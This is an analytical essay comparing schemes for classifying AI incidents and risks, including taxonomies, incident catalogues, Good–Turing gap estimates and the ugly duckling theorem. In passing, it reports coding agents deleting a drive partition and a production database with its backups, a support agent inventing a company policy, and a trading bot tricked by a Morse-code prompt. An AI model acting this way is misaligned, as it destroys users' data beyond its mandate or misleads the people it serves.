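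The main change was to split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two characteristics. Entity records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, and intent records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. His "on purpose" becomes human and intentional, and "by mistake" becomes human and unintentional. The environment is no longer a separate category, so a risk caused by a cosmic ray would probably go under "other". The third characteristic, timing, records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each characteristic has two main values and an "other", which gives the scheme its 27 combinations.

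The MIT scheme's timing characteristic records when the risk occurs, whereas Scott and Yampolskiy's lifecycle stage records when the fault entered the system. The Therac-25's faults entered during design, development and operation, but the overdoses all happened after deployment.

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks, or 86%. Most of the remaining entries lacked the necessary information or did not describe a risk. The coded risks were spread as follows.

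| Characteristic | Shares |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Post-deployment 62%, pre-deployment 13%, other 25% |

The value "Other" is harder to interpret than the rest. For entity, it covers risks from interaction between humans and AI, but also risks whose source is ambiguous or missing from the text, so a thorough account of how a person and a system failed together gets the same value as a sentence too vague to identify a source.

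Programs and people both contributed to the Flash Crash, so the entity is "other". One side meant harm and the other did not, so the coder must choose one side's intent or use "other" again. The likely result is "other, other, post-deployment", which records much less than Scott and Yampolskiy's seven codes. Short schemes with one value per characteristic make incidents easier to count, but they lose the most information when an incident has several contributors.

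Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies such interactions. They also acknowledge that developers now update deployed models continuously, which makes "before" and "after" less distinct. They have not tested whether people outside their team can apply the scheme reliably.

Another difficulty is that they designed the scheme for risks that people have written about, not for events that have happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, MIT's AI Incident Tracker now uses it for incidents too, and adapting risk taxonomies to incidents remains an open problem. Timing, for example, probably has the same value for nearly all incidents, because public reports mostly describe deployed systems. Nickerson and colleagues would reject a characteristic like that because it doesn't distinguish the cases.

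Intent may have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) found some degree of malicious intent in eight (9%) of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. "Malicious" is narrower than "intentional", and the share has probably risen with deepfake scams. Still, 9% is far below the 35% of published risks that are intentional, so intent may divide recorded incidents much less evenly than published risks.

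### Describing the system before it fails

Williams and Yampolskiy take a different approach. They describe the system that contains the AI, and they do so before anything has gone wrong.

They draw on Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents, which concerns systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling, meaning that a problem in one part quickly affects others. According to the theory, such a system will sooner or later have an accident that its operators cannot understand, even if each component is fairly reliable.

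This is the main reason Williams and Yampolskiy prefer system properties to a root cause. If an accident came from several events that happened to combine, naming one of them as the cause is somewhat arbitrary, and fixing it leaves the system just as prone to other combinations. They also point out that hindsight makes it easy to blame designers and operators. And the same fault can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it occurs. An algorithm that exploits a bug in a simulator is a curiosity, but a similar bug in an autonomous vehicle could kill someone.

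Their scheme has eight main properties. The table gives their scores for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech on Twitter in 2016, and for the movements of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

| Property | What it measures | Tay | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Time from the AI's output to its effect | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability | How well people can see the system's state (0–5) | 1 | 3 |
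| Human attention | How often someone checks on it | Minutes | Weeks |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can fix or replace it (0–5) | 2 | 5 |
| Coupling | How strongly it connects to other parts | High | Medium |
| Complexity | How hard its interactions are to predict | High | Moderate |
| Energy level | Energy that the system uses or produces | Low | Low |
| Knowledge gap | How far use has outrun understanding | Medium | Low |

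The first four properties indicate whether a person could step in before a malfunction does harm. The analyst uses coupling and complexity to rate the risk of a system accident. High coupling with complex interactions is rated "catastrophic", as with Tay, and medium coupling with moderate complexity is rated "medium", as with the Roomba. The analyst uses energy level and knowledge gap to estimate the potential damage and whom it could affect, from operators to users, bystanders and future generations. The analyst also estimates the worst damage a malicious person could do by taking control of the AI's output.

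Williams and Yampolskiy attach a recommendation to many of these scores. If the delay is very short and observability or attention is poor, the system needs additional oversight. If correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, it needs a backup that does not use AI. For Tay, they conclude that a person should have checked every tweet before it went out.

Scott and Yampolskiy also coded Tay's failure as accidental, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced at the concept or design stage, with social consequences for a community. None of these codes points to a particular safeguard. They are also hard to reconcile with the coding of the Flash Crash, which Scott and Yampolskiy labeled "malicious", since outsiders exploited an automated system in both cases.

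The system properties also help in analysing the Flash Crash. Williams and Yampolskiy use automated trading as an example of a tightly coupled system with short delays, which can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before operators notice a problem. Their rules would require additional oversight of such a system, regardless of who placed the trades or why. For the Therac-25, an analyst using the same scheme would ask whether operators could see the dose a patient was receiving, which the agency and preventability codes don't cover.

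The scheme fits some harms badly, though. Its energy levels come from research on industrial accidents, and computers count as low-energy systems. If the knowledge gap is also low or medium, the table for potential damage gives the lowest rating, even for software that could wipe out people's savings. The separate estimate of maximum damage would have to make up for this.

The scores are also less objective than they look. Williams and Yampolskiy call complexity "ultimately subjective", because interactions that confuse a novice can look simple to an experienced operator. Outsiders also often lack the information needed to score a system. For Tay, Williams and Yampolskiy write that observability was probably 0 or 1, but that this is hard to say without internal information from Microsoft. They estimate the maximum damage from a Roomba's movements at about $200, but their footnote describes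 a similar robot that got caught in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

Scoring a system in advance does not remove the problem of hindsight either. One of their case studies is HAL 9000, the ship's computer that murders crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They give HAL a 2 with hindsight on an additional scale for how likely an AI is to escape human control. They then say a fairer score would reflect what people knew before the accident, and give it a 0 because its engineers had called it perfectly safe.

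### Testing the case for few characteristics

Advocates can argue that short schemes are quick to apply, make incidents comparable, and leave room for events nobody foresaw. The examples support all three claims to some extent.

A coder using the MIT causal taxonomy needs to know nine definitions, compared with 24 for the subdomains of the MIT domain taxonomy. But coding is quick only when the report contains the answer or the coder guesses. In the Air Canada case, a coder needs only seconds to assign Scott and Yampolskiy's code for a financial loss to an individual, but can't establish the lifecycle stage without knowing what kind of chatbot the airline used.

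Comparability is a strength of the scheme. The Therac-25 overdoses and the Uber crash happened decades apart and involved very different machines, yet both are coded CIP, AN and PS. Someone studying negligence could find both with one search, while a catalogue with entries for "radiation overdose" and "vehicle collision" would list them separately.

The same scheme can also separate incidents that belong together. Scott and Yampolskiy describe several cases of mistaken identity. A Chinese system shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her photograph on the side of a bus. Police in the United Kingdom got many false matches from facial recognition. A man was wrongly arrested after Apple's systems identified him as a thief. Under the scheme, the first two are negligent and the third is accidental, while the first was preventable with great difficulty and the others with some difficulty.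 No combination of codes would find all three without also finding many unrelated failures.

Yampolskiy's matrix is older than today's chatbots, but it can still classify an unforeseen case such as the user who reportedly tricked a trading bot with a prompt in Morse code. The case belongs under "on purpose, after deployment", so no one had to add an entry. However, that cell also contains hackers who rewrite a system's objective and activists who free an AI from a laboratory, so placing the case there does little to show what is new about it.

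This leads to the main objection, that dissimilar failures can share a cell. For example, Scott and Yampolskiy give the same codes (CIP, AN, PS, LT) to the fatal Uber crash and to an incident in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear spray.

Part of the problem is that the scheme does not record severity. Its category of physical consequences covers everything from inconvenience to death, and "individuals" can mean anything from one person to all of humanity. Recording severity would separate these two cases, but not if the bear spray had killed someone. Even then, the remedies would differ, because a warehouse can keep pressurised cans away from its robots, while a car company has to change how its software treats possible pedestrians.

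Different incidents can reasonably share a cell. Scott and Yampolskiy give identical codes to two deaths in which an industrial robot killed a worker. In one, the robot came up behind an operator without warning, and in the other it grabbed a worker instead of a car part. They see both as failures to consider that people would share the robot's space, and keeping people out of its reach might have prevented either death.

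How often unlike cases end up together depends on how many incidents there are and how evenly they are spread. If the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,800 incidents were spread evenly over the 27 MIT combinations, each combination would contain about 67. If nearly all of them are post-deployment, they fall into only nine combinations, with an average of about 200 each. Groups that large may be fine for an analyst who wants to know how often AI systems cause unintended harm, but an engineer who wants to know why cars fail to stop for pedestrians would have to read the records one by one.

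## Building an exhaustive catalogue and estimating what it misses

A catalogue gives each type of failure its own entry, so an engineer who wants to know why cars fail to stop for pedestrians can go straight to the relevant cases, but only if someone has written that entry. Nobody has a complete list of AI failures to check a catalogue against, so its designers have to use the cases they know about to estimate how many types they have missed.

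### Neumann's list of computer risks

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, was collecting computer failures decades before today's AI systems. Scott and Yampolskiy reprint his 1994 list of ten problem sources, which include mistakes in requirements, design flaws, program bugs, wilful misuse, hardware malfunctions and acts of God. They call the list too broad because it covers hardware, which is outside the scope of their paper, and too narrow because it lacks detail on software. For example, program bugs and compiler bugs share one entry, and no entry covers a system that learned the wrong lesson from its data. A chip manufacturer might want more detail on hardware and less on software, so the right level of detail depends on who will use the list.

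*Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2015), a collection of actual cases, shows how a catalogue's headings come to mix different kinds of category and overlap as it grows. It sorts one-line summaries under 39 headings. Some headings are sectors (ships, space), some are harms (privacy problems), some are causes (calendar and clock errors), and one is the game of chess. Many incidents could go under several headings, and Neumann uses a symbol to mark items that he lists more than once.

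His catalogue also has a built-in set of characteristics, such as loss of life, financial loss and human misuse, which he marks with symbols. A wrong keystroke during an upgrade took half of Norway's banks offline for a week, and he tagged the incident "h" for accidental human error and "e" for a faulty upgrade. The catalogue also has two residual categories, a heading for miscellaneous hardware and software problems and a minus sign for problems that none of the other symbols describe. One item with a minus sign is an internet blind date in China between two people who turned out to be married to each other.

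Neumann warned that the list was missing many recent cases because upkeep had become "increasingly labor intensive", and its first heading is "Recent yet-to-be-merged items". He had produced an online supplement, SRI International's *Computer-Related Risks*, instead of a second edition of his book on these cases, and wrote there that there was no other way to keep the printed book up to date.

### Merging published lists

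One way to build a catalogue is to collect published lists, extract every entry and group the entries. Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository this way. For the first version, they retrieved more than 17,000 records, found 43 frameworks and extracted over 700 risks, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Slattery said he worried that decision-makers were relying on incomplete overviews and could develop "collective blind spots".

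To group the risks by domain, Slattery and colleagues began with an existing framework and tried it on 100 risks. Of the risks that didn't fit, the most common concerned AI systems that fail technically or have security vulnerabilities. The team added a category for these and new subcategories for others.

Merging exposed this gap because other published lists did cover technical failures, so it can't expose a gap that all the lists share. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that much writing on AI ethics and policy assumes the systems work and concentrates on dangers such as misuse or loss of control. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that few acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which classifies 202 privacy and ethics incidents, makes the related criticism that taxonomies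 drawn from literature, company policies and regulations neglect emerging problems that those sources have yet to document.

In December 2025 the team added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories to the repository, bringing the total above 1,700, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The new frameworks averaged about 22 risks each, compared with about 16 in the first version, so the number of entries per framework has not fallen, although many of the new entries presumably restate old risks in other words.

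The subdomains, however, have hardly changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists only one fewer than the newer version. Perhaps the first 43 frameworks already covered nearly every type of risk in the literature, or perhaps the subdomains are so broad that almost anything fits. "False or misleading information", for example, would cover most new ways for a chatbot to be wrong.

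### Coding real incidents

The other way to build a catalogue is to start from incidents. Coders describe what went wrong in each one, group similar descriptions into types, and revise the types until further incidents produce no new types, a point researchers call saturation.

Raji and colleagues started with over 800 cases in the AIAAIC Repository. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and the harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged the cases in rounds and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. This produced ten types of failure in four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a system can do.

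AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms combines the two routes. Its designers used case analysis, a literature review and trial annotation of reported incidents, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 subtypes.

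Li and colleagues used both of these taxonomies to code 499 incidents involving generative AI. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms and every failure that contributed. They started with Raji and colleagues' list of failures, which covers only technology that doesn't work. But many of the generative AI tools had done what their users wanted, so Li and colleagues added failures of use. One of these, malicious use, was the most common failure in the set. It applied to 198 incidents (40%), many of which involved deepfakes. The original list was adequate for the incidents of 2012 to 2021 but had no suitable entry for malicious use.

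Two catalogues from 2026 cover newer kinds of system. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studies systems made of several AI components, such as one that retrieves documents and another that writes an answer from them. Paul and Nandy used 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and required each to have a documented root cause, so they could classify underlying causes that press reports rarely reveal. In one case, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed a company's documents but not the model that interpreted users' queries. For nine days the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents, until a user complained.

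Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, study AI agents, systems that take actions for a user. They searched 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, screened 950 candidates and kept 695. They developed a set of types of failure from a random 200 of these and revised the set over more than sixteen rounds. For example, they split one type in two because its incidents differed in what the user could have done about them. They ended with 12 types, which they call failure modes.

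| Catalogue | Main evidence | What it classifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domain taxonomy | 1,725 risks from 74 documents | Mostly harms | 7 domains, 24 subdomains |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Literature and incidents | Harms | 9 types, 69 subtypes |
| Raji and colleagues | 283 incidents | Technology that does not work | 4 groups, 10 types |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | 202 incidents | Privacy and ethics incidents | 4 lifecycle stages, 13 types |
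| Li and colleagues | 499 incidents and earlier lists | Harms and failures of generative AI | 41 harms, 14 failure modes |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 engineering reports | Technical failures between components | 5 categories, 23 modes |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | Breakdowns between agents and people | 3 stages, 12 modes |

None of these lists can replace the others. The deepfake scams that dominate the generative AI list fall outside the functionality list, and the press would probably report the faulty index, if at all, as a chatbot that gave wrong answers.

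### Checking a finished list against incidents

Researchers can test a finished list by applying it to cases that its designers did not use and counting how many fall outside it. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes a large test of this kind, although the list covered mitigations (actions people take to deal with a risk or its consequences), not failures. The list was MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which merges 831 mitigations from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories.

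The researchers collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract what people had done in response. The model grouped these responses into draft categories, which the researchers compared with MIT's list by hand. They added nine subcategories for responses that did not fit. The model then labelled the responses from 6,893 articles, giving each article up to five labels.

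Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 fell in the new subcategories, so about 40% of the recorded responses were of types that the earlier list lacked. The paper's figure of 67% is the 9,629 new labels divided by the 14,365 labels in old subcategories. The new subcategories include withdrawing a system or feature, court action, compensation and denial of responsibility. The outcome of the Air Canada case, a tribunal ruling and a payment to the customer, would probably fall entirely within them.

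The 40% figure probably overstates what the original designers overlooked. Published frameworks mostly advise organisations on managing risk, so their writers had little reason to list lawsuits against those organisations, and few people would call a denial a mitigation. Some of the responses might also have fitted an old subcategory, such as "Incident Response", if the model had not been given a new one. And Popchanovska and colleagues wrote the new subcategories to suit the articles they then labelled. Even so, one of the most obvious responses to a harmful system is to take it out of service, and a list that merged 13 frameworks had no separate entry for it.

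The work by Li and colleagues allows a similar calculation for harms. They found one harm in the incidents that was missing from the literature they had reviewed. In this harm, AI-generated material overwhelms places meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission portals after an influx of AI-written stories. This harm accounts for 26 of the 802 harm labels, or 3%. The researchers also created or heavily altered four other entries, and counting these as misses too would raise the share to 15%.

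Both figures are well below 40%. One possible reason is that the AIAAIC harm taxonomy in their starting list had already been tried on real incidents, while MIT's mitigation list came only from documents. But one list covers harms and the other covers mitigations, so the comparison is weak evidence that coding incidents produces more complete catalogues.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Designers can also estimate the gap without collecting new cases. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that coders have seen exactly once:

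chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ types seen once ÷ cases seen so far

To see why, take n cases and suppose that one of them, chosen at random, arrived last. Its type would have been new only if no other case shared it. If f₁ types occur exactly once, this is true of f₁ of the n cases, so the chance is f₁/n. A real next case should have about the same chance of belonging to a new type, as long as it comes from the same source as the others.

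The same result follows from the probabilities. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n cases is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a new case belongs to a type absent from the previous n − 1 cases. With hundreds of cases, the difference between n − 1 and n is negligible. To use this estimate, the designer doesn't need to know how many types exist or how likely each one is.

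Li and colleagues publish the counts needed to estimate what their catalogue misses. Their frequency chart shows 48 types of harm (41 in their text) and 802 labels. Twelve types appear only once, among them addiction, job loss, property damage and self-harm. The chance that the next label names a type of harm not yet in the catalogue is therefore about 12/802, or 1.5%. Since many incidents have two labels, the chance per incident is higher, about 12/499, or 2.4%. Someone who continued coding similar incidents would expect to find a new type of harm roughly once in every 42 incidents.

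The estimate depends on how finely the designers divide the types. If they merged addiction with over-reliance, which also appears once, the combined type would have two labels and the estimate would fall to 10/802, or 1.2%. If they used only their 12 broad categories, even the rarest, environmental harm, would have two labels. The estimate would then be zero because no category would have just one label. The list would look complete even though the researchers had learned nothing new about AI failures.

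The rarest failure mode in the agent catalogue appears in 38 of the 695 incidents, so the catalogue's Good–Turing estimate is also zero. That is reassuring about the 12 modes as broad groups, but it doesn't show how many distinct mechanisms each one contains. Readers can't do the calculation for compound systems from the published table, because Paul and Nandy list only the three most common modes in each category and group the other eight, which total 24 incidents, under "other".

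As another check on their list, Wang and colleagues examined a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not picked out. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted an existing mode, and concluded that the taxonomy was saturated. The sample is too small to settle this. If one in ten of the overlooked incidents needed a new mode, a sample of 23 would still include none of those about 9% of the time (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09). If relevant incidents are as common in all 2,775 records as in the sample, the search missed about 228 of them, about a third as many as the 695 it found.

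### Why the real gap is probably larger

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that cases are drawn independently and at random from a population that stays the same. None of these conditions holds for incident databases.

The draws aren't random, because journalists and editors choose which events to record. Li and colleagues expect deepfake impersonations to be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand, and problems in data collection and safety design to be under-reported because companies have little reason to disclose them. They add that people who use AI at work or university without permission tend to hide it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* acknowledges that its data missed or under-represented incident types involving companies' internal processes because developers and deployers disclosed so little.

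Good–Turing can't correct for this, because a type that never reaches the press doesn't appear even once in the sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 incidents occur and half are internal failures of types that companies never disclose. A researcher who codes the other 500 and finds eight types that occur once would estimate a 1.6% chance that the next incident is of an unseen type. That may be accurate for reported incidents, but the chance across all incidents is over 50%.

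A comparison of databases gives some idea of how many incidents go unrecorded. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. If the databases had chosen independently, AIAAIC would hold the same share of all such incidents as it does of the other database's, which is six in 16. The total would then be 20 ÷ (6/16), or about 53. The two databases together hold 30, so both would have missed about 23. The true number is probably higher, because both rely on the press and so tend to find and miss the same events. (Ecologists use this calculation, known as capture–recapture, to count animals.)

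The draws aren't independent either. When editors record an unusual case, they may look for similar ones, as Atherton did with manipulated media in Kosovo. The type then has several recorded cases instead of one, and the Good–Turing estimate falls because of the search. Coding rules can have the same effect. Li and colleagues recorded only the two most severe harms in an incident, so a rare but milder third harm would not appear in their counts.

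Technology also changes the population of incidents. Before chatbots could write a passable short story in seconds, a designer could not have predicted floods of AI-written submissions from past incidents, however many they had studied. Existing types can also become more common. Li and colleagues coded self-harm once, although some suicides may be among their five cases of loss of life. Mengesha and colleagues queried the AI Incident Database about self-harm and found 12 matching records for 2025 alone.

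Finally, the estimate gives the share of incidents that would be of a new type, not the share of harm they would cause. If a new type accounts for only 2% of incidents but one of those incidents kills hundreds of people, a designer who accepted a 2% gap will have missed the most important failure. Past cases also offer the least evidence about rare, severe events.

### Finding remedies and prompting designers

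A catalogue's main advantage is that a specific entry can point to a specific remedy. Paul and Nandy tested safeguards on a six-component system by deliberately causing faults, running 100 trials for each fault with and without each safeguard. With "circuit breakers", which cut off a failing component so that the others stop waiting for it, a failure reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Requiring components to check the type of data they exchange eliminated 92% of integration failures. No single safeguard dealt with more than 40% of the failure modes, so an engineer has to know which type of failure is likely before choosing a safeguard.

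These results apply to one test system. The researchers took their 23 faults from their own catalogue, one for each failure mode, so the experiment does not measure how well the safeguards work against failures missing from the catalogue.

Raji and colleagues' entry for "conceptually impossible" tasks calls for a very different remedy. It includes systems meant to detect criminality from a person's face. The data have no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict, so better training data or more testing won't help, and the sensible response is not to build the system. In the MIT causal taxonomy, such a system might be classified as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", the same as a sound product with a bug.

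A detailed catalogue can also separate cases that a broader list groups together, such as court filings with invented citations and Moffatt's bereavement fare. Li and colleagues classify the court filings as both hallucination, because the system made up false information, and improper use, because a professional failed to check it. Improper use would not apply to Moffatt, who was an ordinary customer reading an airline's website. Training users would help with the court filings, but in Moffatt's case the airline has to fix its chatbot.

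Catalogues can also draw designers' attention to problems they would otherwise overlook. Someone building an agent that tidies files will probably consider that it might delete the wrong one, but may not consider whether the deletion can be undone. The list by Wang and colleagues has an entry called "no effective repair". Its example is a Google coding agent that was asked to clear one project's cache and instead deleted an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A designer who reads this can restrict the agent to reversible commands. Wang and colleagues suggest going through all 12 entries this way before deployment, although they don't compare designers with and without the list.

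Listing known risks may help people discover new ones. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) listed previously identified risks and reported that classifying them revealed several more.

### Overlap, size and false assurance

Catalogue entries tend to overlap, and longer lists leave more room for overlap. Wang and colleagues allow several modes per incident and assign 1,142 labels to 695 incidents. This does little harm when a designer wants examples, but the modes' shares of incidents add up to well over 100%.

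Similar incidents also fall under different categories in different catalogues. An AI support agent called "Sam" at the software company Cursor told customers that a login bug was the result of a policy that didn't exist. This closely resembles the Air Canada case, and in MIT's list it would probably go under false or misleading information. Wang and colleagues use it to illustrate "unclear agent role", because customers took Sam's answer for an official statement from a company representative. Both labels are reasonable, but someone searching the agent catalogue for invented policies would have to know to look under roles.

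Even a specific entry can cover dissimilar failures. Wang and colleagues put two incidents under "no timely intervention": an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts final before it was played, and a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody had time to step in in either case, but the remedies differ. A news app could hold back alerts until someone has checked them, while the company needed to deny the agent permission to delete its backups.

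More entries would separate such cases, but coders would have to learn more definitions, and AIAAIC's list already has 69 subtypes. Someone also has to maintain the list, and Neumann's experience suggests that one person cannot do this indefinitely.

The most serious objection is that an exhaustive catalogue can give false assurance. A developer who has checked every entry in a list described as comprehensive may conclude that the system is safe, but the list cannot show which entry is missing. Designers can reduce this danger by publishing how many cases each type has, where the cases came from and when they occurred. Readers can then calculate the Good–Turing estimate themselves, and a developer of AI agents can see that a list based on incidents from 2012 to 2021 contains hardly any evidence about them.

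## Choosing when it is unknown which features matter

Designers of both catalogues and short schemes have to choose which features to record before anyone knows which ones are relevant to risk. One natural response is to record as much as possible and work out later what matters. A good argument supports this approach, but logic and statistics limit what it can achieve.

### What an unrecorded feature hides

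Suppose a database holds 200 chatbot incidents, all classified in the MIT causal taxonomy as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Within a year, 20 of them happen again at the same company, a recurrence rate of 10%. In 40 of the 200 cases, the company had never checked its chatbot's answers against its published terms, but the database has no field for this.

| Group | Incidents | Recurrences | Rate |
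|---|---|---|---|
| Answers never checked | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Answers checked | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Whole cell | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The 10% rate is inaccurate for both groups. A regulator with enough staff to inspect 40 of the companies would reach about four of the 20 where the incident will recur if it chose at random, and 16 if it used the extra field to choose.

The missing field also makes trends misleading. If 100 of the next 200 incidents have unchecked answers instead of 40, about 42 will recur and the cell's recurrence rate will rise to 21%. An analyst would see the rate double and might conclude that chatbots had become worse or companies more careless about repairs, although the rate within each group had stayed the same.

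Analysts can't recover the difference from the existing fields. Someone has to return to the 200 cases and find out what each company had checked, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot or deleted the logs. Leaving out a feature that matters is therefore harder to correct than recording a useless one, which analysts can ignore.

They also need a record of the outcome. The AI Incident Database files repeats of an incident as variants, so an analyst could count them, but only the ones people report. If journalists watch some companies more closely than others, the recurrence rate will partly measure press attention.

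### Why a complete list gives no grouping

Recording everything would still not tell designers which incidents belong together. Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved a result in the 1960s that he named the ugly duckling theorem. If every possible predicate counts equally, any two distinct objects have the same number of predicates in common, so an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. (A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, such as "is white".)

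Four incidents can illustrate this: the Air Canada chatbot, the robotaxi in the flooded road, a court filing with citations that a chatbot invented, and a deepfake investment scam. Two predicates that are true of exactly the same incidents count as one here, so a predicate is defined by which incidents it includes. Each of the four can be included or left out, which gives 2⁴ = 16 predicates.

Any two of the four incidents share 2² = 4 predicates, because a predicate that includes both can either include or exclude each of the other two. By this count, the Air Canada case is no more like the court filing than it is like the robotaxi, though most people would say it is.

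| The predicate is true of | Chatbot and court filing | Chatbot and robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair | A chatbot wrote something false | A transport company deployed the system |
| The pair and the scam | Someone relied on false content | The case did not concern a court filing |
| The pair and the remaining incident | Nobody intended harm | Nobody intended harm |
| All four | AI was involved | AI was involved |

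For n distinguishable objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, adds that another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first object and another 2ⁿ⁻² of only the second. If resemblance is the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has, then any two of the four incidents in the example have a resemblance of 4/(4 + 4 + 4), or one third. The fraction is the same for any larger finite number of incidents. Blumson also quotes a version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman that leaves out the predicate true of nothing. This reduces the 16 predicates to 15, but any two incidents still share four.

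Blumson examines several ways to exclude artificial properties, which in an incident database might include "did not concern a court filing", and finds that many of them don't help. If only properties that something actually has are allowed, the result stays at one third, because no pair shared the excluded ones. If only the most specific descriptions count, no two objects share any, so resemblance is always zero and every incident would be in a class of its own. His own solution is to keep the properties but weight them by how natural or important they are.

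*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) proposes weights that do not depend on anyone's judgement of importance. Each predicate's weight depends on the length of the computer programs that pick out its objects, so simpler predicates count for more. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly length matters, and when length has no effect, the objects become indistinguishable again, as in Watanabe's theorem. This weighting restores differences between objects, but a simple predicate can be irrelevant to risk, as "happened on a Tuesday" probably is.

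No database counts every logical combination, so one with 60 equally weighted fields can still produce groups. But its designers have already weighted the predicates by giving everything outside those fields a weight of zero. Including ten fields about transport would make the Air Canada case look more like the robotaxi case, while including ten about false text would make it look more like the court filing. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the theorem as one case of a broader relativity that comes from logic and language.

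Choosing an outcome to predict, such as recurrence, helps only if designers also favour some predicates over others. Suppose the Air Canada error and the invented citations recurred, the other two incidents did not, and an analyst wants to predict whether a fifth incident will recur. With five incidents there are 32 predicates, and exactly two match the record so far, one that includes the fifth incident and one that excludes it. If both count equally, the record gives no basis for predicting whether the fifth incident will recur.

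The theorem is therefore compatible with recording many features, but it shows that even a long list of them isn't a taxonomy until someone decides which ones matter. Experience can inform that decision only if there is enough of it.

### Too few incidents for too many cells

If designers classify incidents by every recorded feature at once to avoid choosing among them, the cells soon outnumber the incidents. Even Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme, with one code each for consequence, agency, preventability and lifecycle stage, has 9 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 864 cells. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1836, which would average about two incidents per cell.

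Two incidents are too few to establish a cell's recurrence rate. If the true rate is 10%, there is an 81% chance that neither incident recurs (0.9²), and if it is 40%, the chance is still 36% (0.6²). An analyst who sees no recurrences has therefore learned very little about the true rate.

Incidents would be spread less evenly across the 864 cells than the average suggests. About 100 cells would be empty even if incidents fell into them at random, and more would be empty in practice because incidents cluster. Of the 148 that Atherton grouped by theme, 27 concerned scams and only five concerned employment, pricing and profiling. Scott and Yampolskiy also allow an incident to have several codes each for consequences, agency and lifecycle stage, which makes 511 × 15 × 4 × 63 possible descriptions, or nearly two million.

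The OECD monitor's 18,935 entries would average about 22 per cell. That is enough to identify some very high recurrence rates, but a cell with a true rate of 10% would still show no recurrences about one time in ten. The monitor also counts hazards, so not all its entries could help estimate how often harm recurs.

Analysts can avoid this problem by testing one characteristic at a time. Agency has four values, so the same 1,836 incidents would average 459 per value. But this method fails if a feature matters only in combination with another, for example if unchecked answers are dangerous only when customers can't reach a human. To find such a combination, analysts have to cross the two fields, which makes the groups smaller again.

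### Chance findings

Testing fields one at a time can also produce false findings. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose a database has 60 fields and none is related to recurrence. An analyst who tests each one at the 5% level should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 to appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The 60 fields also form 1,770 pairs, and testing every pair would produce about 88 false findings.

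The same problem appears in machine learning. A post on the ugly duckling theorem at 37steps, a pattern recognition site, notes that adding many combinations of the original features makes a classifier overtrain, meaning that it learns chance patterns in its training examples. The post concludes that someone must have a good idea of which features to choose, knowledge that incident researchers lack.

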